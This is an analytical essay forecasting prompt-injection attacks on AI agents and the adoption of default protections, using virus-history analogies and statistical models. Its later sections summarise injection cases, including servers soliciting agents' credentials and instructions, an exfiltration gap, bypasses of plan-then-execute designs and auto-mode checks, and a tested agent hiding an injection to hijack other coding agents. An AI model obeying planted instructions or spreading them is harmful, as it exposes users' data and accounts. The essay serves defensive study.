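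Some measures can hide growth. A talk from Southern Methodist University (SMU, 2003) cited a separate survey in which 82% to 94% of organisations detected a virus or worm each year from 1997 to 2003. That percentage had little room to rise, while ICSA's infection rate rose fivefold over the same years. A survey of the percentage of companies that have suffered an attack on an agent will reach the same limit if attacks become common.

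Exponential forecasts of virus growth had already failed once by then. According to Tech Monitor, Peter Tippett, who ran an antivirus company, predicted in the early 1990s that viruses would affect up to 8 million PCs, directly or indirectly, within two years and cost $5–10 billion over five years. Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) called this forecast "infamous".

White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, used IBM's records to show that the number of new viruses found per day was rising roughly in a straight line. They wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records". They were right to doubt Tippett's forecast of exponential growth, but such scepticism didn't keep anyone from missing a new kind of virus. Concept had appeared two months before they presented the paper, and infections at ICSA's sites then rose more than elevenfold in eight years.

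### From a 32% rise to a doubling time

Google's scans of public web pages, which found 32% more malicious injected instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025, are the nearest thing agents have to a growth rate for attempts. If growth continues at the same pace, the doubling time is

3 months × ln 2 / ln 1.32 = 7.5 months

and the yearly factor is 1.32⁴, or about 3. By the end of 2027, 22 months after the second scan, there would be almost eight times as many malicious instructions.

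This estimate is very uncertain. *Epidemiology and Computer*, an old essay on virus forecasting, warned against "curve-fitting and extrapolation from two (rather shaky) numbers", and Google has published only the ratio of its two numbers. The size of the counts matters a great deal, because small counts vary proportionally more by chance. The table shows approximate 95% ranges for two invented pairs of counts, both of which rise by 32%.

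| November count | February count | Range for the three-month change | Range for the yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 | −9% to +91% | 0.7 to 13 |
| 5,000 | 6,600 | +27% to +37% | 2.6 to 3.5 |

The small counts are compatible with anything from a decline of 30% a year to a thirteenfold increase. Even the range for the large counts is too narrow, because it treats every instruction as a separate decision by a separate person, when one person with an organised tool could produce the whole increase in an afternoon. In the larger academic survey of the same web archive, all the injected instructions came from 285 sites. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, found the same templates on several sites and suspected that such tools were in use.

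The scan dates and the size of the archive make the estimate more uncertain. If the two scans were four months apart, from the beginning of November to the end of February, the doubling time would be 10 months and the yearly growth factor 2.3. If Google compared raw counts, an increase in the monthly copy from 2 billion to 3 billion pages could raise the count by 50% with no new attacks.

Google at least repeated the same search, whereas counts of reported incidents also rise when people look harder. In the weeks before 6 March 1992, news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands of PCs, and later millions. People rushed to buy antivirus software, and virus incidents at the companies IBM monitored reached a record. According to White and colleagues, most of what people found was other viruses that had been on their machines for days or weeks. The Stoned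 virus turned up about three times as often as Michelangelo, and reports fell below their earlier level in the following months. A widely reported attack on an agent could easily cause a similar rise in reports.

By coincidence, the logistic curve fitted to the ICSA surveys also grows about threefold a year at first. Actual infections then levelled off within about five years. A factor of 3 is therefore a reasonable guess for the growth in attempts over the next year, but not a good basis for forecasting 2030.

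Exposure is no easier to estimate. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports data from the security company Human Security, in which web traffic from AI systems nearly tripled in 2025 while human traffic grew by about 3%. But only about 1.7% of the AI traffic came from agents that carry out tasks in a browser. Nearly all the rest came from programs that collect pages for training models or for immediate use. These programs have no access to a user's mailbox or money, so the growth in their traffic is a poor measure of growth in agents' tasks.

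The chance of success has no trend at all yet, since the available tests each measured it at one time. A forecaster can still set out scenarios. In this table, exposure and attempts per task both triple in a year, and only the chance of success differs:

| Scenario | Chance of success | Successful attacks after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Defences don't improve | Unchanged | 9 times as many |
| Defences improve as much as antivirus protection did in 2003–04 | Falls by 45% | 5 times as many |
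| Defences improve dramatically | Falls by 90% | 10% fewer |

The factors also influence one another. Attackers put more effort into a target when it has more users and more attacks on it succeed, so a large improvement in defences could also reduce the number of attempts. It could equally lead attackers to make many more attempts to get the same income.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

A fitted curve doesn't explain why growth stops. White and colleagues used a model from the study of disease that does. A machine in this model is either infected or not. Each infected machine passes the virus on at an average rate *β* per day, which they called the birth rate. Users discover and clean infected machines at a rate *δ*, the death rate. If *I* is the fraction of machines infected, and any machine can infect any other, then

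d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(1 − *I*) − *δI*

The first term is new infections, which can occur only on uninfected machines, and the second is removals. When few machines are infected, the outbreak grows if *β* is larger than *δ* and dies out if *β* is smaller. The ratio *R* = *β*/*δ* is the number of machines that each infected machine infects, and *R* = 1 is the epidemic threshold.

If an infected machine infects another every 10 days on average and stays infected for 20 days, *R* is 2, and infections at first double about every 14 days. They level off at 1 − 1/*R* of all machines, which here is half. If users find infections twice as fast, *R* falls to 1 and the virus can't cause an epidemic.

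The simple model doesn't easily explain why real viruses levelled off at a small percentage of machines. An equilibrium of 1% would require an *R* of 1.01, and it would be odd if every successful virus came so close to the threshold. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) offers two explanations. People mostly swapped files within small circles, so an infected machine soon ran out of new contacts, and growth was slower than exponential. Well-run companies also checked neighbouring machines whenever they found an infection, a practice Kephart and White compared to a "kill signal".

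IBM's records suggest that such measures worked inside companies. Kephart and White report that the average incident infected 3.4 PCs while antivirus measures were first being introduced, and 1.6 in 1991. In a simple model where an incident starts with one machine and *R* is below 1, the average size is 1/(1 − *R*), so *R* fell from about 0.7 to about 0.4. This conversion is rough because Kephart and White also counted incidents in which no PC was infected.

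The model can also test NCSA's 1997 claim that full-time, up-to-date protection on 30% of the world's PCs would nearly end the virus problem through "herd immunity". If a fraction *p* of machines is immune, each infected machine infects only *R*(1 − *p*) others, so the virus dies out when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*.

| Machines infected by each infected machine, without protection | Share of machines that must be immune |
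|---|---|
| 1.43 | 30% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

The claim holds only for viruses that spread very weakly, with *R* no higher than 1.43. NCSA's own survey cast doubt on it, because infections had at least doubled in a year even though about 40% of the PCs already had software that scanned for viruses full-time in the background. Six years later, 98% of respondents told ICSA that at least 90% of their machines ran antivirus software, but the infection rate was about ten times the 1996 rate.

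The surveys may not disprove NCSA's claim, because they covered large organisations and the claim concerned the world's PCs. Home PCs may have had much less protection, and viruses kept arriving from outside. In 1997, 42% of sites traced their latest infection to a diskette from someone's home. But the more basic mistake was to treat protected machines as immune. Scanners missed many new viruses, so the model should multiply coverage by effectiveness. If 90% of machines have a scanner that stops 30% of new infections, only 27% are in effect immune. On the first day of a new worm, that figure may be close to zero.

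The same correction applies to agents. Even if every agent has a filter that blocks known injected instructions, most agents may still be vulnerable to new ones.

NCSA also projected that the number of Concept incidents could triple in 1997. Its sites reported 10,750 incidents for January and February, and at that rate the year's total would be 64,500, or 2.6 times the total for 1996. This calculation assumes no further growth, which could make the ratio too low, but respondents remembered 1996 less well than the two recent months, which could make it too high.

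Nobody seems to have published the count that would settle the matter, but there is some evidence about what happened next. *Virus Longevity* (Bridwell and Yaneza, 2003) lists Concept as the top virus in ICSA's 1997 and 1998 surveys, but near the bottom of the top ten in 1999. Concept's share of reports to Virus Bulletin fell from about 18% in 1996 (Virus Bulletin, *Virus Prevalence*, 1996) to 1% in Virus Bulletin's table for 1999. Total reports grew five- to sevenfold over that period, so the number of Concept reports fell by more than half. Macro viruses as a group were still widespread, and a forecast for the whole group based on Concept's decline would have been badly wrong.

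White and colleagues found that changes in computers explained such rises and falls better than antivirus software did. Jerusalem, a virus that infected program files, was among the most common in 1990 but caused only five incidents at IBM's monitored companies in 1994. Windows 3 often wouldn't start on a machine with a file virus, so users had to get rid of the virus even if they didn't know it was there. Boot viruses let Windows run normally and kept spreading. In 1994 the researchers used this difference to correctly predict that boot viruses would increase and file viruses would decline. Their 1995 forecast considered new operating systems and networks, but not macros.

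Among attacks on agents, the model applies only to text that agents pass to one another. *R* has no meaning for instructions hidden in web pages, because their number depends on attackers' decisions. For text that does spread, forecasters need to know how many agents receive it, how often they obey it, and how long it stays in place before someone removes it. A worm that moves between assistants in one company would run out of contacts as quickly as a virus on office diskettes, but one that reached a public skill store would not.

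### Rare large attacks

Waiting times are more useful than growth rates for forecasting a first mass outbreak or a first large loss, because growth rates are little help without a series of past events to extend. The milestone dates give a waiting time for each older technology.

| Technology | First case in the wild | First mass outbreak or large loss | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macros | July 1995 | March 1999 (Melissa) | 3.7 |
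| Plug-ins | May 2005 | April 2012 | 6.9 |
| Extensions | July 2010 | Early 2015 | 4.6 |
| npm packages | July 2017 | October 2021 | 4.2 |

That makes four events in 19.4 years of waiting, or a rate *λ* of about 0.21 a year. A Poisson process assumes that events occur independently at a constant average rate. The probability of at least one event in *t* years is then

P = 1 − exp(−*λt*)

For one year this gives 19%, and for five years 64%.

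Four events are too few to determine the rate precisely. A gamma distribution can represent the uncertainty with two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like a count of past events and the years of observation behind them. The average rate is *a*/*b*. If *n* more events occur in another *T* years, the new values are *a* + *n* and *b* + *T*. Averaging over all the possible rates changes the formula to

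P = 1 − (*b* / (*b* + *t*))^*a*

The older technologies supply the starting values (the prior), *a* = 4 and *b* = 19.4. The attack on Cline in February 2026 was probably the first case in the wild for agents that read outside content. There has been no confirmed mass outbreak or large loss in the 0.8 years since, so *a* stays at 4 and *b* rises to 20.2. The probability of such an outbreak or loss by 31 December 2027, about 13 months away, is 1 − (20.2/21.3)⁴, or 19%. Over five years it is 59%.

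Reasonable changes to the inputs move the 13-month estimate by a few points:

- Dating the first mass macro outbreak from Concept in mid-1996 raises it to 21%.
- Dating npm's first large loss from the Trust Wallet theft of December 2025 lowers it to 16%.
- HyperCard was attacked in the wild but has no confirmed mass outbreak, so its years should count as waiting without an event. If its viruses circulated for 10 years, the estimate falls to 13%.
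- If evidence emerges that planted instructions steered Binance's AI tool, the first large loss has already happened. Counting it as a fifth event gives a 23% chance of another by the end of 2027.

The assumption of a constant rate is more doubtful. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the waiting times should be about equal to their average, which is 4.9 years. The four waits have a standard deviation of only 1.4 years, and none is shorter than 3.7 years. This suggests the risk is low at first and rises as more people use a technology and more criminals learn to attack it. The evidence is thin, because several of the dates are only the latest possible ones. Counting Concept as an outbreak would also shorten the first wait to about a year.

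A forecast can allow for a rising risk by measuring waits in exposure instead of years. One unit of exposure is a year of use at the level the technology had reached when it was first attacked in the wild. If use multiplies by *g* each year, the exposure over *t* years is (*g*^*t* − 1) / ln *g* units. If use of each older technology grew by 30% a year, the four waits become 6.3, 19.5, 8.9 and 7.7 units, or about 42 in total. The rest of the calculation is the same, with units in place of years.

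| How waiting is measured | Growth in use of agents | Chance of a mass outbreak or large loss by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Not used | 19% |
| Exposure | 30% a year | 13% |
| Exposure | Threefold a year | 35% |
| Exposure | Tenfold a year | 87% |

The estimate now ranges from 13% to 87%, depending almost entirely on how fast the use of agents is growing, which only the vendors know. Threefold growth is the middle case because it matches the rise in AI web traffic, although little of that traffic came from agents. The 30% growth rate for the older technologies is also an assumption. If they grew faster, their waits represent more exposure, and the estimates for agents fall. The method also assumes that the first year of one technology carries about as much risk as the first year of another, even though Word had far more users in 1995 than agents with access to a wallet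 had in early 2026. Until vendors publish task counts, 35% is a better starting estimate than 19% because the use of agents is clearly growing faster than the use of Word did, but the range around it should be wide.

Forecasters shouldn't use the rate for first outbreaks to predict later ones. SMU listed nine major virus and worm outbreaks from Melissa in March 1999 to Sobig.F in August 2003. The eight after Melissa came at about 1.8 a year, almost nine times the rate for a first outbreak. Their timing fits a Poisson process fairly well. The yearly totals were 2, 1, 3, 0 and 3, and at this rate about one year in six should have none. If a first mass attack on agents occurs, forecasters should expect the next within months and not take one quiet year as a sign that the danger has passed.

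The losses varied much more between outbreaks than the timing did. SMU quoted estimates by the research firm Computer Economics that put losses from five of the outbreaks at $14.5 billion in total. LoveLetter accounted for $8.7 billion of that, or 60%. These figures are uncertain, since the estimate quoted for Melissa was $1.1 billion, while the FBI's was $80 million.

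## Estimating when protections will become standard

As attacks increase, vendors face pressure to protect users by default, but they can take decades to respond. The table shows how many years each older technology took to reach each stage of defence, counting from its first attack in the wild. "Waiting" means the technology had not reached that stage by December 2026.

| Technology | First attack in the wild | Warning | Optional control | On by default | Removal |
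|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macros | July 1995 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 27.0 | Waiting after 31.4 |
| Plug-ins | May 2005 | About 9 years before | About 8 years before | 9.9 (Flash 14.2) | 10.3 (Flash 15.7) |
| Extensions | July 2010 | Before the first attack | Up to 1.5 | 3.8 | Waiting after 16.4 |
| npm packages | July 2017 | 8.9 | At least 1.3 years before | 9.0 | Waiting after 9.4 |

The 27-year figure for macros depends on what counts as a default. A week after Melissa appeared, Microsoft (1999) announced that Word 2000 would automatically disable macros unless a trusted source had signed them. Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook would still only warn the user. A new copy of Word 2000 therefore had this protection by default about four years after Concept appeared.

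Microsoft later weakened that default. *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* equates the 2007 default with the old Medium level, at which Office asked users what to do. The 27-year figure is the time Microsoft took to adopt a default that users could not undo with a click.

The 3.8 years for extensions could be too short. Chrome's 2014 rule restricted where extensions came from, but an extension from the official store could still turn malicious. If we measure instead to Manifest V3, which stopped extensions from downloading new code, the wait was about 15 years.

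### Allowing for unfinished cases

Some of these waits haven't ended. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the record stops before the event happens. Leaving them out makes waits look too short, because the unfinished ones tend to be longer.

At the end of 2021, extensions and plug-ins already had default protections, which had taken an average of 6.9 years to arrive. Macros had gone 26.4 years without them, and npm 4.4 years. All four now have them, after an average of 12.4 years, so a forecaster in 2021 who averaged only the first two would have predicted little more than half the actual figure.

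The Kaplan–Meier method uses the unfinished cases too. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of technologies that still lack the protection after *t* years. Each time a technology gets the protection, the forecaster multiplies the previous estimate by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number that got it at that point and *n* is the number still under observation just before. A censored case counts in *n* until its record stops and then drops out. With the data available at the end of 2021, the calculation goes as follows:

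| Years since first attack | What happens | Still under observation | Multiply by | Share without a default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Extensions get a default | 4 | 3/4 | 75% |
| 4.4 | npm's record stops | 3 | – | 75% |
| 9.9 | Plug-ins get a default | 2 | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| 26.4 | Macros' record stops | 1 | – | 37.5% |

Earlier data would have given a 37.5% chance that a technology still had no default protection after ten years. In today's data no waits are censored, and the share of technologies without default protection falls to 75% at 3.8 years, 50% at 9.0 (the median wait), 25% at 9.9 and zero at 27.0. The final zero means only that nobody has observed a wait longer than 27 years.

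With four cases, the range from 3.8 to 27.0 years has an 87.5% chance of containing the true median wait. Each case is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the chance that all four fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. A forecast for one new technology is even less certain. If its wait is equally likely to take any place in the order of the five, it has a 60% chance of falling within that range.

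The median depends just as much on what counts as a default protection. Counting Word 2000 as the default for macros lowers it from 9 years to about 4, while counting Manifest V3 as the default for extensions raises it only to 9.9.

Only plug-ins have reached removal, after 10.3 years, and the other cases are still censored. The npm record is only 9.4 years long, so npm has already dropped out of the calculation by that point. With three cases left, the estimated share that has not reached removal falls to 2/3 and stays there. There is no median wait for removal, because more than half of the cases may never reach it.

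### Why some defaults took longer

Several explanations could account for the different waits. The table sets them against the four cases.

| | Macros | Plug-ins | Extensions | npm packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mass outbreak to default | 23.3 years | 3.0 years | Default came first | 4.7 years |
| Who controls updates | Microsoft, with slow updates in the 1990s | Browser makers, with automatic updates | Google, with automatic updates | GitHub, but developers choose when to upgrade |
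| Legitimate work affected | Many business documents | Sites that still used plug-ins | Extensions from outside the store | Packages that build or download programs when installed |
| Who bore most of the losses | Users and employers | Users and employers | Users and employers | Users and employers |
| Substitute | None for many documents | Video and animation built into browsers | The official store | Approval for each package |

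Protections can become standard without a visible disaster, and a disaster doesn't guarantee that they will. Melissa made headlines around the world, but the lasting default protection against macros came 23 years later. Attacks can still prompt quick decisions. GitHub announced compulsory two-factor login less than two weeks after the hijackings of coa and rc, and pnpm blocked install scripts less than three weeks after the attack on Rspack.

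A demonstration puts much less pressure on a vendor than a real attack does. Saccone told npm about the possible worm on 4 January 2016. According to CERT/CC's *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* (2016), npm replied within four days that install scripts were working as intended and that anything short of disabling them would lead to "a cat-and-mouse game". In *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm added that it could halt all publishing if a worm appeared. GitHub changed the default only after worms had spread repeatedly.

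A vendor's control over updates affects how quickly a new default reaches users, but not when the vendor decides to introduce it. According to Office Watch, Microsoft had no process for updating Office quickly when the Melissa virus struck. By 2022 it could release the macro block and withdraw it within months, although businesses on the slowest update schedule still got the final version over five months after ordinary users.

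The amount of legitimate work that a protection would disrupt explains more about when it becomes standard. In 1999 Microsoft counted over 2.3 million professional solutions built with Office, many of which presumably used macros. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn’t last! Microsoft turns off the Office security*, attributed Microsoft's July 2022 reversal of its default macro blocking to companies that still relied on macros from outside.

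Restricting install scripts could affect many installations even though only 2.2% of npm packages have them, according to a figure cited in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, because an average package brings in 79 others. If scripts were spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the 79 had a script would be 1 − 0.978⁷⁹, or 83%. The real figure could be quite different, since the packages that many others depend on may be more or less likely to have scripts. Semgrep's *RIP post/preinstall scripts* (2026) describes some uses that a block interrupts, such as database tools compiling code for the user's machine and the browser-testing tool Puppeteer downloading a copy of Chromium. Approving scripts for individual packages lets this work continue.

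npm also had a competitor to copy. pnpm's earlier block on install scripts gave GitHub evidence that developers could cope.

Having a substitute seems to matter most for removing a technology. Plug-ins are the only technology in the table that vendors removed, and vendors did so once browsers could play video and animation without them.

Users and employers bore most of the losses in all four cases, so that can't explain why some protections took longer than others to become standard. It may explain why they generally took a long time. Vendors hear immediately when a default breaks a customer's work, but the losses from an attack fall on someone else.

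Four cases are too few to separate this many explanations, but they fit best with a combination of two. The more work a protection interrupts, the more damage vendors tolerate before they switch it on, and the harm from repeated attacks eventually outweighs the disruption.

### Warnings and approval requests

A warning is easy for a vendor to add because it breaks nothing and leaves the decision to the user. But the user often lacks the information to decide, especially when a document comes from a stranger. Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* acknowledged that the Office 97 dialog was only as effective as the user's familiarity with the document.

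People also get tired of warnings. Microsoft's *WD*, a list of frequently asked questions about Word macro viruses, includes a question from a user who wanted Word to stop "prompting me all the time". By 2007 Microsoft had concluded that most users dismissed security warnings to get on with their work, and that they treated files from colleagues and files from the internet the same way. Its redesign was meant to avoid questions that users couldn't answer, but users still had to decide whether to enable macros.

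Criminals took advantage of this by putting pictures in their documents with instructions to click. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) reports that the company had found hundreds of thousands of such documents since early 2015. Some criminals altered the pictures so that people could still read them but security software couldn't. Companies could buy better filters or block macros by policy, but Check Point Research argued that only Microsoft could protect a teenager who used a free antivirus program.

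Approval requests in AI agents have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to judge.

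Many users had also found ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off altogether.

Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During a coding task, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

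The alternative was auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews each action before it runs. It blocked the dangerous command in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%), and that rate didn't fall in longer sessions.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the classifier and a human reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

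The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. Its data from real use also favor auto mode, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

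### How well automatic checks stop injections

A mistaken command and an attack are different problems, so Anthropic also paid the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect prompt injections, ten times each, against several coding agents.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
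| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The test shows little about what auto mode adds for Claude, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Codex's automatic review cut successful attacks by 69%.

The true rate can be above zero even when the measured rate is zero. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 0.4% for 720 trials. But these trials repeated the same 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario nearly always have the same outcome, the 720 trials count as only about 72, and the limit is about 4%.

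In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. Willison (2026) notes that it was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed instructions planted by the attacker. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt. Willison agreed that automatic checks were better than constant approval requests, but still wanted a sandbox, which uses fixed rules to restrict an agent's access to files and networks.

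One advantage of automatic checks over users is that vendors can improve them. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, attacked the classifier on Anthropic's behalf and suggested changes. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

### Protections for agents at the end of 2026

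Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March 2026. It became the default in Claude Code less than five months later, on 14 August. Macro blocking took over six years to go from optional to default, and blocking npm's install scripts took at least ten.

Business customers are getting the default later, as they did with Office. Anthropic said in August that it planned to include Enterprise and API customers within about a month. On 22 October it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, but only on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them.

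Other protections have reached different stages:

| Protection | On by default | Optional or less developed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on actions | Claude Code and most Claude apps, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Codex has an automatic review mode |
| Isolated machines | Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent | Researchers advise users of coding agents to set up their own |
| Limits on outgoing requests | Claude's web-reading tool and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode |
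| Vetting of skills | – | Liu and colleagues rated it minimal in early 2026 |
| Keeping outside text away from the agent's plan | – | Researchers have proposed designs and found ways round them |

Google told business customers in May that Gemini Spark would run each task on a fresh virtual machine and keep the user's credentials away from the agent. But text/plain points out that a fully sandboxed agent can't reach the accounts it needs to book a restaurant or send an email. Competition makes companies less willing to accept this limit, because each fears that a less cautious rival will release a more capable agent.

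Limits on outgoing requests work by fixed rules, so an attacker can't get past them with persuasive wording, but the rules can have gaps. Claude's web-reading tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also followed links within pages. In July, a researcher used these links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap. In January, researchers had found a similar flaw in Claude Cowork's list of permitted sites.

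Some designs try to keep outside text from influencing the agent's decisions. In one, called plan-then-execute, the agent makes its plan before it reads any outside content and can't change it afterwards. Brodt and colleagues describe a way around this, in which planted text takes effect only when the user makes a later request.

Some protections for agents come from the platforms around them. In June 2026, GitHub stopped untrusted automated tasks from altering stored files that more privileged tasks also use. The attack on Cline had relied on this weakness four months earlier. The fix limits the damage a hijacked agent can do but doesn't make the agent harder to hijack.

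A protection could also become standard because governments require it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that people dangerously misunderstand prompt injection, and it advises limiting what a hijacked system could do. This advice doesn't oblige vendors to change their defaults, so it isn't enough to establish a norm.

### Dates for the next steps

Announced dates are the best guide to the next few months. GitHub estimated that npm 12 would arrive in July 2026, and it did. On 31 July, about when planned, GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced the first limits on tokens that bypass two-factor login. The ban on publishing directly with them is still due in January 2027. Microsoft's macro block and Anthropic's change for business customers both ran months behind schedule.

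Forecasting when protections will become standard for agents in general requires defining "standard." Under a loose definition, protections are standard once at least three of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft ship their main agent with an automatic check or sandbox on by default for both personal and business customers. Anthropic and Google are already close to doing this.

The package managers give some idea of how quickly rivals copy a protection. npm blocked install scripts 18 months after pnpm. Dependabot adopted a default waiting period less than three months after pnpm, but npm's was still optional after seven months. An 18-month lag from August 2026 would end in February 2028, and business customers could take another six months. A reasonable range for the loose test is therefore 2027 to mid-2028.

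A stricter test is whether agents have a default limit similar to the macro block. Text from outside could not cause an agent to make a payment, contact a new recipient or run a program unless the user had already allowed that kind of action. Ordinary software would enforce the limit regardless of the model's output. The starting estimates are based on the waits in the older technologies, counted from the attack on Cline in February 2026. The percentages use Laplace's rule because a Kaplan–Meier estimate would assign zero probability to a default before late 2029.

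| Deadline | Older technologies with a default after the same wait | Chance | Chance if Word 2000 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 17% |
| End of 2030 | 1 of 4 | 33% | 50% |
| End of 2036 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 83% |

Measuring from the first public demonstration instead changes the estimate only slightly. The median time from demonstration to default protection was 10.3 years, which moves the midpoint for agents from early 2035 to mid-2033.

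For skills, the equivalent step is to require approval before an installed skill can run its scripts. The closest comparisons are browser extensions and npm packages, where the waits were 3.8 and 9.0 years. Counting from the malicious email tool server of September 2025, waits of the same length would end in mid-2029 and late 2034. Based on only these two cases, there is a one-in-three chance each that the step will come before mid-2029, between the two dates, or after late 2034.

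Removal doesn't need a date yet, because an agent that reads mail or web pages has no substitute for text written by other people.

These forecasts should require the default to stay in place for at least six months, because Microsoft's first attempt to block macros by default, in 2022, lasted less than three months on the preview channel.

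## Adjusting the forecast for what is different about agents, and testing it

Agents differ from technologies like Word and npm in at least seven ways that the starting estimates don't account for. For each difference, a forecaster has to decide which part of the forecast it changes: exposure, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the wait for a default protection.

### Seven differences

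Office could block macros because it can distinguish a macro from ordinary text. A language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, so a simple default block is harder to build and will probably take longer to arrive. The chance that an attack succeeds is also unlikely to fall to zero. David C contrasts this with databases, where parameterised queries guarantee that the software never treats a visitor's input as a command.

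Trusting known sources doesn't solve the problem. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's servers answered ordinary requests with text asking AI agents for the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's instructions. The developer who found the text confirmed that it came from Alibaba's domain with a valid certificate. Alibaba called it a countermeasure against automated abuse and said it would stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied, but an exception for trusted publishers, like the one Office makes for macros, would have let the text through.

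Prompt injection also succeeds by chance, so an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives benchmark figures for one attempt and for 15. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed if each had the same independent chance *p*, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
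|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured figures are lower than they would be if attempts were independent, presumably because some tasks are easy to attack and others nearly impossible. Repeated attempts still multiply the chance of success by six to eleven. A forecast of attacks by criminals who target one person repeatedly should use the 15-attempt figure, while a forecast of attacks from pages that an agent encounters once should use the single-attempt figure.

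Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 simulated tasks. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, which supports forecasting successes by multiplying attempts by a fixed rate. These rates overstate how often attacks would succeed in everyday use, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

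Faster adoption exposes more users to attacks. Willison noted that when the agent OpenClaw was two months old, it had over 114,000 GitHub stars, which developers use to bookmark projects. Stars measure interest more than use, so the count suggests that adoption is growing fast but doesn't show how fast.

Vendors update most agents centrally, so any one attack stops working sooner. In August 2026 Willison described researchers' method for extracting models' hidden reasoning. The researchers had reported it to the AI companies, and it had stopped working by the time they published. Central updates help less when there is no single fault to fix. Microsoft had 144 days to deal with the self-copying instructions that Håkon Måløy demonstrated in Word, but still had no fix for that whole class of attack.

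Developers can also lower an attack's chance of success by retraining the model to resist attacks. The chance of success within 15 attempts fell by 64% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but only from 20.8% to 20.0% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Retraining can also backfire. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. A forecaster should therefore allow for a moderate fall in the chance of success, but not assume that every company will achieve it.

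Attackers and defenders both use AI, and the number of attempted attacks should rise because automation makes them easier. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was testing agents with some safety filters turned off when one tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to Willison, the agent hid a prompt injection in a bug report to hijack other coding agents. The attempts failed. Defenders have gained too, for example from the automatic checks in Claude Code. Miessler (2026), in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, expects attackers to benefit more as unrestricted open models improve, but nobody has measured which side gains more. That uncertainty is a reason to widen the forecast's range for the chance that an attack succeeds without shifting the range up or down.

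Finally, most agents run on a small number of models, so one piece of hostile text may work in many products. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 tasks and on nine models. Reliance on the same few models mainly raises the size of the largest expected attack, because many agents can fail at once.

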